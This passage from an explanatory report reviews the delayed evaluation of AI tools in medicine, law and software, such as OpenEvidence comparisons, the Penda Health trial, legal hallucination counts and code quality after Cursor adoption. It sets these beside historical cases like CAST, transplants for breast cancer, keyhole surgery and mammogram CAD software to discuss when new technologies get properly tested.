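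Soon afterwards, another group's paper, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), reported the opposite. The group took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, again without knowing which tool had written them. The main measure was the share of comparisons a tool won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, sources, completeness and ease of checking.

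This study had many more raters than the first, and they came from 36 states rather than a single institution. But OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the raters. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2 percent completed the evaluation. About half of those who did had an OpenEvidence account. None of the researchers works for the company, though one, Anupam Jena, co-wrote the *JAMA* study of its users with three of its employees.

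Feng and colleagues checked several of these worries. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without an account and on questions from HealthBench, but by smaller margins. Its accuracy score on HealthBench was +14.1. Longer answers tended to get better ratings for accuracy, and GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter of the two answers.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. According to Feng and colleagues, Oermann's real questions came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, while their own came from OpenEvidence. In each study, the questions came from users of the kind of tool that won. Doctors may well choose a tool to suit the question. Adam Rodman, a physician who studies AI, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If most doctors do the same, each study used questions that suited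 the tool that won.

In a third blinded comparison, *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, raters preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking, a general chatbot, to both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, even though Prof. Valmed is certified in Europe as a medical device.

All three studies can help a doctor choose between tools, but she can't learn from them whether her patients would be better off if she used no tool.

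### Doctors working with a chatbot

In a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians gained little from using GPT-4, perhaps because they discounted answers they disagreed with.

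The same group then tested decisions about what to do next for a patient, which are closer to what doctors mostly ask chatbots about. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and also spent longer on each case. A hospital that relied only on the diagnosis trial would have underestimated the tool.

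Doctors may trust AI more now than they did in those trials. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which senior internists rated AI-written advice as highly as a human specialist's. They followed recommendations about equally often whether they believed the source was an AI or a human specialist. This trust helps patients if the advice is good, but it also means doctors will pass on more of the AI's mistakes.

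Some of those mistakes could be expensive rather than dangerous. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reported that, across 200 cases, AI models recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose. Extra tests sometimes find a disease that a doctor would have missed, but they also produce false alarms and more tests. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who likes OpenEvidence, told Spichak that following all its recommendations for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources".

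In *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 physicians who had used ChatGPT on three mock cases. The physicians said they used their own knowledge and experience to pick out what was relevant, and how far they trusted an answer depended on how much they already knew. This should work well in a doctor's own specialty and badly outside it, where many questions to OpenEvidence fall.

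### A trial with real patients

The best evidence on patients comes from Kenya. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics, uses a tool called AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who treat patients without a doctor present. One of them, named Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's suspected heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed, and that the child would otherwise have been sent home.

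Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to Penda clinics with and without the AI tool. Clinicians who had it made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

Researchers at the University of Birmingham then led a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics, which *Nature Medicine* published in the summer of 2026. They assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to use the same record system without it, and followed more than 9,600 patients. The clinicians with AI wrote better notes and made better treatment plans. But according to ReachMD, treatment failed in 2.2 percent of visits with the tool and 2.0 percent of visits without it, which was not a statistically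 significant difference. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* concludes that the tool was safe but didn't significantly change short-term outcomes.

The tool may still have had an effect. With about 4,800 patients in each group, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more, so the tool might have prevented nearly a fifth of failures or increased them by more than a third. The real interval is probably wider, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. A short trial would also miss most of the benefit of finding a heart defect early.

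The trial shows why it is risky to stop at the middle rungs of the ladder of evidence. If the researchers had measured only notes and treatment plans, they would have reported a clear success.

The result may not apply to American doctors. AI Consult warns clinicians about possible mistakes without being asked, whereas OpenEvidence answers the questions a doctor thinks to ask. Clinical officers in Nairobi also have less training than American physicians and fewer specialists nearby, so they might gain more from such a tool.

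### Invented cases and quieter errors in law

Lawyers first learned of their tools' failures from the courts. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Legal publishers then began selling research tools that look up real cases before answering, and some advertised them as free of invented cases.

In 2024, when lawyers were already using those tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues released *Hallucination-Free?*, which tested them on about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a *hallucination* if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis's tool hallucinated on about 17 percent of the questions and Westlaw's on about 33 percent. GPT-4 with no legal database hallucinated on 43 percent, so the legal tools were an improvement, but they fell far short of their advertising.

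A year later, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomised trial with 127 law students. Students using Vincent AI, which draws on a legal database, made up about as few sources as students with no AI. Those using o1-preview, a general OpenAI model, made up more. Both tools made the students more productive on most tasks.

The best-known count of real failures is a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in 2025. He collects court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. He had found 2,334 by November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, though more than 800 involve lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

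Charlotin logged 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a fall of 19 percent while AI use was probably still growing. He mostly credits better models and tools. The decline is encouraging, though the latest counts may rise a little as he finds more decisions.

Charlotin doesn't think the problem is major. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. He is probably right about invented citations in court papers. A few hundred cases a quarter, from dozens of countries, is a tiny fraction of what lawyers and litigants file.

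But the database covers only mistakes that somebody caught and a court wrote about. An opposing lawyer can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but may need much longer to see that a real case doesn't support the argument. A judge may never see a bad contract. Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the counts.

Newer tests have begun to look for less obvious errors. Harvey, the legal AI company, had models write briefs and checked them against real court records. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Software can easily flag an invented case, but only a lawyer who knows the client is likely to notice a needless concession. As models improve, Charlotin's count could fall to almost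 nothing while clients still lose cases because of AI errors.

Tests like Harvey's mostly use federal cases because federal records are in one place, but the great majority of American cases are in state courts.

### Code quality after adoption

Software is the exception to the usual order, because researchers tested the security of GitHub Copilot before it went on sale in 2022. GitHub released a limited preview in June 2021, and by August Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues had tested it in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. They gave it 89 programming situations in which a careless programmer could easily create a known type of security flaw. About 40 percent of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable.

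The researchers chose risky situations on purpose, so the rate in ordinary work was surely lower, and they didn't test human programmers for comparison. Later experiments with a comparison group had conflicting results. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it was secure. But in *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023) had 58 students write a program in the language C, and those with AI produced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10 percent higher than those without it.

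Experiments like these last a few hours, but code often stays in use for years. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed real projects for longer, comparing 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Programmers added three to five times as much code in the first month after adoption, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from *static analysis*, software that scans code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30 percent and stayed up. The code also became 41 percent more complex, by a standard measure.

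He and colleagues found that these two increases helped explain why the early speed didn't last. A team that accepts a lot of AI-written code in one month may spend later months working around it. Static-analysis warnings are an imperfect measure, because many point to harmless code, and some of the increase may reflect larger projects. The researchers also couldn't identify every project that used AI, because some left no trace of it, so some of the comparison projects may have used it too.

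Coding agents seem to have a similar effect. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) looked at open-source projects before and after their first contribution from an agent. Projects that already used an AI editor got little or no lasting increase in speed. Warnings rose by about 18 percent and complexity by about 35 percent, whether or not the project had used AI before.

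Newer agents may write cleaner code, and they can find and fix old flaws. Neither study of open-source projects measured how often the finished software failed or was breached.

### Why the tests came late

One cause is that companies replace models faster than researchers can study them. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024, two years before the results came out. Kerman and colleagues published their interviews in 2026, but the physicians had used ChatGPT-4. The *Nature Medicine* comparison included three general models, and the study by Feng and colleagues that same month used newer versions of two of them. OpenEvidence launched three new models in September, as Bruce reported, so neither comparison covers the models its users have now. Feng and colleagues could identify the version of OpenEvidence they tested only by its date, because the company doesn't give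 it a number.

Old tests still have some value. A newer model will probably make fewer mistakes, but doctors may be just as likely to ignore its good advice or accept its bad advice. A company can't fairly dismiss every unfavourable result as out of date while advertising favourable ones from the same period.

Researchers also need access to the product. TechTarget notes that the makers of clinical AI tools don't publish the tools' design, the underlying models or the training methods. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, didn't give Magesh and colleagues access to its main AI research tool when they began their tests. They first tested another of the company's products, and got access to the main tool only after publishing their early results.

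Benchmarks avoid some of these delays because researchers can reuse the same questions, but the questions leak into training data. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of new questions but has memorised the answers to 70 percent of those on a test. It will score

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88

or 88 percent. Researchers can prevent this by keeping their questions secret, but then nobody else can check the work. Oermann's group released only a sample of its real questions. Feng and colleagues published all of theirs, so future models may train on them.

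Companies have the data, the access and the money to run tests quickly, so they are involved in many of the studies. OpenEvidence surveyed the physicians for Feng and colleagues, OpenAI staff helped to write the first Penda study, and Harvey designed its own test of legal briefs. These studies are useful, and Harvey's results were not flattering to AI. But a company can choose which questions to ask and needn't publish a result it dislikes, and readers can't see the studies that go unpublished.

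Nobody had to pay for a trial before these tools spread. A company whose chatbot most doctors already use has little to gain from a trial, since a good result would add few users and a bad one could drive many away. A hospital could pay for one, but every other hospital would benefit without paying. A rival has a motive to test the leading chatbot, but few people would trust its results.

Cost is a weaker excuse for skipping some tests than others. Feng and colleagues say the cost of repeating expert ratings makes it hard to keep their benchmark up to date. Their physicians made 1,156 comparisons and typically took 127 seconds over each, or about 41 hours in total, which would cost roughly $12,000 at $300 an hour. Recruiting physicians and analysing the results would cost more, but a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in advertising revenue could afford to pay an independent group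 to repeat the ratings every month.

Cost is a better excuse for not running outcome trials, because they can require so many patients. To reliably detect a fall in treatment failures from 2 percent to 1.6 percent of visits, the study in Kenya would have needed about 35,000 patients, more than three times as many as it had.

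## Medical technologies that spread before their trials

Doctors adopted many drugs, operations and machines before anyone had run a trial large enough to measure their effects on patients. Researchers have since run large studies of some of them, so we can now check how often the early adopters were right.

### Seven stages from promise to discredit

McKinlay (1981), in *From “Promising Report” to “Standard Procedure”*, divided the typical career of a medical innovation into seven stages:

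1. **Promising report.** A newspaper or journal describes success in a few patients, usually without a comparison group.
2. **Professional adoption.** Doctors, hospitals and medical schools take it up.
3. **Public acceptance and payment.** Patients ask for it, and the government or insurers agree to pay.
4. **Standard procedure.** It becomes the normal treatment, and researchers publish many studies of it, most of them poorly controlled.
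5. **Randomised trial.** Somebody finally compares it fairly with the alternative.
6. **Denunciation.** If the result is unfavourable, professionals attack the trial.
7. **Erosion.** Doctors gradually give the treatment up, usually once they have a replacement.

McKinlay, a sociologist at Boston University, put the point of no return at the third stage, when public funding begins. The trial comes two stages later, when it is much harder to run. Many people consider it ethical to give an untested treatment to every patient but unethical to withhold it from some patients to test it.

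He also quotes the physician Thomas Chalmers on how a small pilot study can prevent a proper trial. A doctor first tries a new treatment on a few patients to find the right dose. If they do well, he feels he can't deny it to half of the next group. If they do badly, he feels he can't give it to anyone else. If they do about as well as usual, he loses interest. Chalmers proposed randomising from the first patient.

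Weak studies accumulate when a treatment spreads without a trial. By 1972 researchers had published 152 English-language studies of an operation that tied off an artery in the chest to treat heart disease. Only two were properly randomised, and both found the operation worthless.

McKinlay warned that not every innovation passes through the stages in order. He was probably also too pessimistic in thinking that the overwhelming majority of innovations ended up discarded or discredited. Two of his main examples of unproven technology, CT scanning and coronary bypass surgery, are still widely used, and later trials found that bypass surgery helps some patients with severe heart disease live longer. He was right that the evidence was missing in 1981, but that did not show that the technologies were ineffective.

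### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. People with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so cardiologists thought that suppressing the beats would save lives. Two new drugs suppressed them well. Flecainide came on the American market in 1986 and encainide in 1987, according to *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997).

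The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the two drugs for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors also prescribed them widely for harmless extra beats. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, blamed this on a large marketing campaign in which journal advertisements played down the drugs' ability to cause rhythm disturbances themselves. By April 1989, according to the manufacturers, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs.

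The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether the drugs saved lives. Its investigators first gave patients encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and used a portable heart monitor to check whether the extra beats went away, which was the usual measure of whether the drugs worked. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only those patients entered the randomised part of the trial. Some continued on the drug that had worked for them, and the rest got a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (*Preliminary report*, 1989). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated.

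An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the extra deaths. A doctor with 20 such patients would have expected 0.6 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.5 with them, and a sudden death after a heart attack seems to need no explanation. The result surprised researchers too. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found it especially surprising because the patients had only a moderate risk of dying from a rhythm disturbance.

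The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which sponsored CAST, announced the result to the press before most doctors had heard of it. Frightened patients phoned their doctors, and the Ohio State Medical Association drafted an emergency resolution in protest. But Maloney explains that alerting doctors separately would have taken months, during which more patients might have died.

Sales of the type of drug that CAST had found harmful soon fell by 75 percent, but sales of the broader class of rhythm drugs fell by only 12 percent in the year after the trial. Doctors had largely stopped using the harmful drugs but kept prescribing others in the class. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes the continued testing of moricizine, which investigators also had to stop after early deaths. The move to safer rhythm drugs was slow, according to AHRQ's *Doctors are prescribing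 fewer and safer antiarrhythmic drugs than in the 1980s*.

Nobody knows how many people the drugs killed. The writer Thomas Moore alleged in his book *Deadly Medicine* that the deaths were comparable to the losses in a war. Anderson and colleagues looked for those deaths in national statistics and didn't find them. Deaths from coronary disease fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, even while the drugs were popular. That is good evidence against a toll of 6,000 or more a year, but a few thousand extra deaths in total could easily go unnoticed among the hundreds of thousands of Americans who died of heart disease each year.

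### Bone-marrow transplants for breast cancer

High doses of chemotherapy kill more cancer cells than normal doses, but they also destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. Oncologists therefore removed and stored some of the patient's own marrow or blood-forming cells, gave a dose that would otherwise have been fatal, and then put the cells back. They first used these transplants for breast cancer in the late 1970s, and the treatment became common in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Tumours often shrank, and early studies suggested that patients lived longer. But most of the studies had no randomised comparison group, and doctors had chosen women strong enough for a transplant, who might have lived longer anyway.

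Insurers at first refused to pay for bone marrow transplants for breast cancer, which they considered experimental. *Is comparative effectiveness research effective?* (Howard, Kenline and colleagues, 2010) reports that the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of American insurers, repeatedly reviewed the evidence and found it insufficient. But newspapers ran stories about insurers denying mothers their last chance, and patients sued. In 1990 a federal judge ruled for one of them, Pamela Pirozzi, reasoning that patients who had to wait for statistical proof would never get state-of-the-art care (The Incidental Economist, *The rise and fall of bone marrow transplantation for breast cancer*).

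In the best-known case, the insurer Health Net refused to cover a transplant for Nelene Fox, a Californian. She paid for it with $212,000 in donations and died eight months later, at 40. A jury awarded her family $89 million, most of it to punish the company, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). In 1994 the federal government ordered its employees' health plans to cover the treatment, and eleven states eventually required insurers to do so.

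*The controversy over high-dose chemotherapy with autologous bone marrow transplant* (Mello and Brennan, 2001) reports that more than 41,000 patients had the treatment in the 1990s. As many as five in 100 died from it, according to *Bone marrow transplantation* (Testing Treatments). At that rate, the treatment would have killed up to about 2,000 women.

The treatment's popularity also delayed the trials. Fewer than 10 percent of the women who had it during the 1990s were in a randomised trial, because joining one meant they might get ordinary chemotherapy instead. Richard Rettig, who co-wrote a book on the episode, described the women's reasoning in Oncology NEWS International's *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle*: "why enter a clinical trial when the treatment is already available?" Trials that should have taken about three years took seven.

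The first randomised result came from South Africa in 1995. Werner Bezwoda reported that women with advanced cancer survived for 90 weeks after high-dose treatment, compared with 45 weeks after standard treatment. In May 1999 researchers presented two American trials and a Swedish one that found no survival advantage, while Bezwoda presented a second favourable trial. Auditors then went to Johannesburg, where they got records for only 58 of the roughly 154 patients Bezwoda had reported in the second trial. All 58 seemed to have had the high-dose treatment, and the auditors found no sign of acceptable randomisation in either trial (Weiss, Hudis and Beveridge, 2001, *On-site audits of the two clinical trials reported from South Africa*).

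Within a year of the mixed results, doctors were doing fewer than 20 percent as many of these transplants as at the peak in March 1998. California Healthline's *BREAST CANCER* had predicted in 1999 that the results might "do little to help women decide". Howard and colleagues studied 122 hospitals and found that most seemed to stop because patients stopped coming, not because the hospitals decided to. The median hospital stopped 15 months after January 1999, while those that had taken part in the American and Swedish trials took 21 months, though some may have been finishing other trials. More than 1,500 women had the treatment in the two years after the results came out.

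Later evidence is slightly more favourable to the treatment than its reputation suggests. Berry, Ueno and colleagues (2011), in *High-Dose Chemotherapy With Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, pooled the records of 866 women with advanced disease from six trials. High-dose treatment kept the cancer from getting worse for a median of 11 months instead of 8.3. Median survival was 2.16 years instead of 2.02, a difference of about seven weeks that could have been due to chance. Oncologists were right that tumours responded, but the longer remission gave the women little or no extra time to live.

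### Keyhole gallbladder surgery

Surgeons used to take out a gallbladder through a long cut in the abdomen. In the keyhole operation, *laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, they work through a few small holes with long instruments and watch a camera image on a screen. A report of the operation first appeared in a medical journal in 1989. By 1993 surgeons used it for at least 80 percent of gallbladder removals in the United States and Canada, although they had to relearn the basic movements of surgery.

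Patients wanted smaller scars and a faster return to work, and surgeons didn't want to lose them to competitors. More than three-quarters of the American surgeons who adopted the operation said that keeping up with the state of the art was a very important reason, and as many said the same about improving outcomes. Surgeons in more competitive markets adopted it earlier. Large law firms watch their rivals in a similar way.

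Many surgeons learned the operation in a short course and then started operating on patients. The most serious early problem was damage to the bile duct, the tube that drains the liver. Surgeons can mistake it for the nearby duct they are supposed to cut, and the patient may need major repairs. *Bile duct injury after laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, by MacFadyen and colleagues, reports 561 major injuries in 114,005 American operations from 1989 to 1995, or about 0.5 percent. Most estimates for open surgery are between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. At 0.5 percent, a surgeon who did 50 operations a year had a 78 percent chance of causing no such injury that year.

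The risk of a bile-duct injury depended heavily on how much practice the surgeon had. In 1995 Michael Moore and Charles Bennett analysed 8,839 keyhole operations by 55 surgeons. They estimated that the risk was 1.7 percent in a surgeon's first operation and 0.17 percent in the fiftieth. A surgeon's first patients therefore took most of the risk, while later patients got an operation about as safe for the duct as the old one.

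Professional societies reacted fairly early. The American College of Surgeons issued a statement in 1990, and a society of keyhole surgeons published guidance in 1991 on who should be allowed to operate. Complications have since declined, according to *Surgical societies seek control of the “laparoscopic revolution”* (Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, 2021).

*Delayed assessment and eager adoption of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* finds that formal assessment played little part in the spread of keyhole gallbladder removal, though later studies were generally favourable. In 2006, Frederik Keus and colleagues pooled 38 randomised trials and found that patients who had the keyhole operation went home about three days earlier than those who had open surgery, with no clear difference in complications or deaths.

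But the advantage may have come from the smaller wound rather than the camera. In a trial published in 1996, Ali Majeed and colleagues in Sheffield randomised 200 patients to the keyhole operation or to ordinary surgery through a small cut. Everyone got the same dressings, so that patients and nurses couldn't tell which operation each patient had had. Both groups stayed in hospital for a median of three nights and recovered at about the same speed. If someone had run that trial in 1989, surgeons might have made smaller cuts and avoided many of the early injuries, but by 1996 few wanted to go back to open surgery.

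### Software that marks mammograms

The fourth case is *computer-aided detection*, an earlier generation of medical AI. The software analyses a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and marks spots that might be cancer. The radiologist reads the image first, then looks at the marks and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The FDA approved the first such system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in 1998.

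In a promising early test, researchers ran the software on old mammograms on which radiologists had missed a cancer that was visible in hindsight. It marked 89 of the 115 missed cancers, or 77 percent. But the test didn't measure how radiologists would respond to the marks. Only about five in 1,000 women who come for screening have cancer, so nearly all the marks a radiologist sees are false alarms, and she learns to dismiss them.

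Starting in 2001, Congress required Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, to pay extra when radiologists used the software. Manufacturers could then show a clinic how the software would pay for itself. By 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of the software's effects in ordinary practice. They examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which started using the software during the study. At those seven, the share of healthy women who correctly got an all-clear fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, which means 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about 20 percent. The centres found about as many cancers with the software (4.20 per 1,000 mammograms) as without it (4.15).

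A 2015 study by Constance Lehman and colleagues addressed most of the possible objections to the earlier findings: that seven centres were too few, that radiologists were still getting used to the software, and that it was analysing scanned film. The study covered 625,625 digital mammograms, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 85.3 percent of cancers with the software and 87.3 percent without it, with about the same share of false alarms. The 107 radiologists who had worked both ways also found a smaller share of cancers when they used the software. They may have relaxed when it marked nothing, but the study was not randomised and can't establish the cause.

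The software could be more useful in Britain, where two people normally read each screening mammogram. In a trial that Fiona Gilbert and colleagues published in 2008, one reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, and two readers without it found 199. The software could therefore save the second reader's time. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each image, so clinics added the software to that radiologist's work and gained little from it.

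American practice barely changed after Fenton's study. Nine years later, in 2016, more than 90 percent of digital mammography centres still had the software, according to a survey by Keen and colleagues. Medicare eventually folded the extra payment into its price for a mammogram. Newer AI for mammograms, which learns from far more images, did much better in a large Swedish trial, so the old software's failure is a poor guide to how newer software performs.

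### Why some practices end quickly

Doctors gave up the transplants unusually fast. Howard and colleagues compared them with other treatments that had done badly in studies, and the heart drugs and the mammogram software can be added to their list:

| Practice | Use after the unfavourable evidence |
|---|---|
| Transplants for breast cancer | Under 20% of the peak after one year |
| Encainide and flecainide | About 25% of earlier sales |
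| Calcium channel blockers after a heart attack | About 25% of the peak after three years |
| Breathing machines for chronic lung disease | About 50% after three years |
| Hormone replacement therapy | 62% of the peak after two years |
| Doxazosin for high blood pressure | 78% of the peak after three years |
| Computer-aided detection | Over 90% of centres nine years later |

The measures differ, so the order is only approximate. But a transplant was gruelling, expensive and sometimes fatal, and patients had good reason to avoid it once they heard that it didn't help. The news about encainide and flecainide made the front page of the *New York Times*. Hormone therapy use fell further in regions where the media covered the trials more. The mammogram software did no obvious harm, took the radiologist little time and brought in money. A woman who had an unnecessary biopsy was usually just relieved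 that she didn't have cancer.

An AI chatbot that turned out to give no benefit would be more like the mammogram software than the transplants, because it is quick and painless to use and a doctor who gave it up would lose a convenience.

### How often established practices fail

These cases are famous partly because three of them went badly. In a 2013 study, Vinay Prasad and colleagues looked for a more general figure by reading every original article the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. They found 363 that tested an established medical practice. In 146 (40 percent), the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse, a result called a *medical reversal*. Another 138 (38 percent) confirmed the practice, and the remaining 22 percent were inconclusive.

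The 40 percent reversal rate may overstate the share of all medical practices that don't work, because researchers rarely spend millions of dollars testing a practice that nobody doubts, and a leading journal is more likely to publish a surprising result. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 established practices don't work. If researchers test half of those 100, because they look suspicious, and one in twelve of the other 900, they will test 50 practices that don't work and 75 that do. They will find a reversal rate of 40 percent, though only 10 percent of all the practices don't work.

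The true rate could also be higher than 40 percent if doctors are so attached to some useless practices that nobody manages to test them. The transplant trials nearly failed for that reason. The figure is a share of practices rather than patients, so a common mistake counts the same as a rare one.

Prasad's figure therefore can't serve as the probability that a new AI tool will fail. It better supports the more modest claim that long use by many experienced doctors doesn't reliably weed out practices that don't work. If it did, researchers would have had trouble finding 146 such practices in one journal in ten years.

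### Good treatments that came late

Patients can also die while doctors wait for proof that a treatment works. In 1992, Elliott Antman and colleagues examined randomised trials of drugs that dissolve the blood clot behind a heart attack. They added one trial at a time, in order of date, and recalculated the combined result at each step. By 1973 the combined evidence was strong enough to conclude that the drugs reduced deaths, but most textbooks and review articles didn't recommend them for routine use until the second half of the 1980s, about 13 years later.

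In ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients published in 1988, 9.2 percent of patients who got the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase died of a heart attack, stroke or similar cause within five weeks, compared with 12 percent of those who got a placebo. At those rates, the drug might have saved about 2,800 of every 100,000 suitable patients who went without it.

Doctors in 1973 had some excuse, because the trials were small and seemed to disagree, the drugs could cause dangerous bleeding, and hardly anyone combined trials in that way at the time. But Antman and colleagues also found that many of the experts who were slow to recommend these drugs were recommending lidocaine to prevent rhythm disturbances after a heart attack, though trials had found no survival benefit from it. Those experts were following a plausible theory about heart rhythm instead of the trials, so too much caution or eagerness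 alone doesn't explain their advice.

Some valuable practices spread slowly because their benefits are hard to see. Anaesthetics caught on within months while sterile surgery took decades, according to Cognition and Culture's *The spread of medical innovations*, which discusses an article by the surgeon Atul Gawande. Surgeons could tell at once that anaesthetics stopped patients from screaming, but infections appeared days later and had many possible causes.

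One can weigh the two kinds of mistake against each other. Let p be the probability that an untested treatment works, B the deaths it would then prevent per 1,000 patients, and H the deaths it would cause per 1,000 if it turned out to be harmful. While a trial is running, it is better to hold the treatment back from other patients if

(1 − p)H > pB

or, rearranged, if p is less than H/(H + B). Taking B = 28 from streptokinase and H = 46 from the heart-rhythm drugs gives a threshold of 62 percent. A doctor who was more confident than that should have used the treatment, and one who was less confident should have waited.

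Nobody knows these numbers in advance, and McKinlay's enthusiasts would have put p close to 1. The formula also assumes that early use doesn't change how long the trial takes. In the transplant case, early use more than doubled that time, which is a reason to wait even when p is somewhat above the threshold. If the likely harm is small, as when a doctor uses a chatbot to find a paper that she then reads, the threshold is low and it makes sense to use the tool straight away.

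### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

The heart-rhythm drugs are the closest parallel to the trial of AI Consult in Kenya. The drugs reduced extra heartbeats and AI Consult improved treatment plans, but neither improvement led to the better outcomes people expected. However, the drugs killed people, while AI Consult did no detectable harm. METR had the same difficulty as the transplant researchers when developers declined to join its second trial because they didn't want to work without AI.

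But AI software changes far more often than a drug does. Every encainide pill contained the same molecule, so the 1989 CAST result still applies to the drug. A trial of a chatbot may be out of date by the time it is published. Keyhole surgery is a better comparison here. The operation was much safer in 1995 than in 1990, so a final judgment based on its first year would have been wrong. Frequent changes are a reason to repeat tests of AI tools rather than skip them, since a new model can also be worse than the old one at some tasks.

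Doctors also start using chatbots without anyone buying them. In McKinlay's scheme, an innovation needs somebody to pay for it before it can become standard. Insurers' refusals to pay for the transplants at least forced a public argument about whether the treatment worked. OpenEvidence reached most American doctors without going through that payment stage. Researchers could track the decline of the transplants in a registry and of the heart drugs in sales figures, but if doctors stopped trusting a free chatbot for one kind of question, only the company could see it.

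A chatbot also has many uses, so it makes little sense to judge it as a whole. Even flecainide had more than one use. After CAST, researchers studied it much more for atrial fibrillation, a disturbance in the heart's upper chambers, and doctors still prescribe it for that in suitable patients. A chatbot could likewise be excellent for looking up drug doses and bad at deciding who needs surgery. A trial of one use can't show whether the others are safe, and nobody will run a large trial of them all.

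AI's biggest advantage over these technologies is that a company can correct its software everywhere at once. In 1989 doctors had to contact their patients one by one to tell them about encainide, and every new keyhole surgeon had to learn the technique by operating on patients, who bore the risk of his mistakes. If OpenEvidence learns that its chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, it can fix the answer for hundreds of thousands of clinicians overnight. But a faulty update could also give all of them the same bad advice on the same day.

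Someone still has to find an error before anyone can fix it, and it took a randomised trial to find the one in the heart-rhythm treatment. Some problems also come from how people use the software. If radiologists missed cancers because they looked less carefully when the computer marked nothing, a more accurate program would have left fewer cancers unmarked but might have made the radiologists even less careful.

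## Testing a tool while it is being rolled out

Studies of a new technology tend to come either before it works properly or after it is in wide use. In 1987 the health economist Martin Buxton wrote about British attempts to evaluate heart transplants, and concluded that it always seems too early for a rigorous study until it is "suddenly too late". Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), in *NICE's early value assessment*, use this remark, now called Buxton's law, to describe how hard it is to time studies of digital health products.

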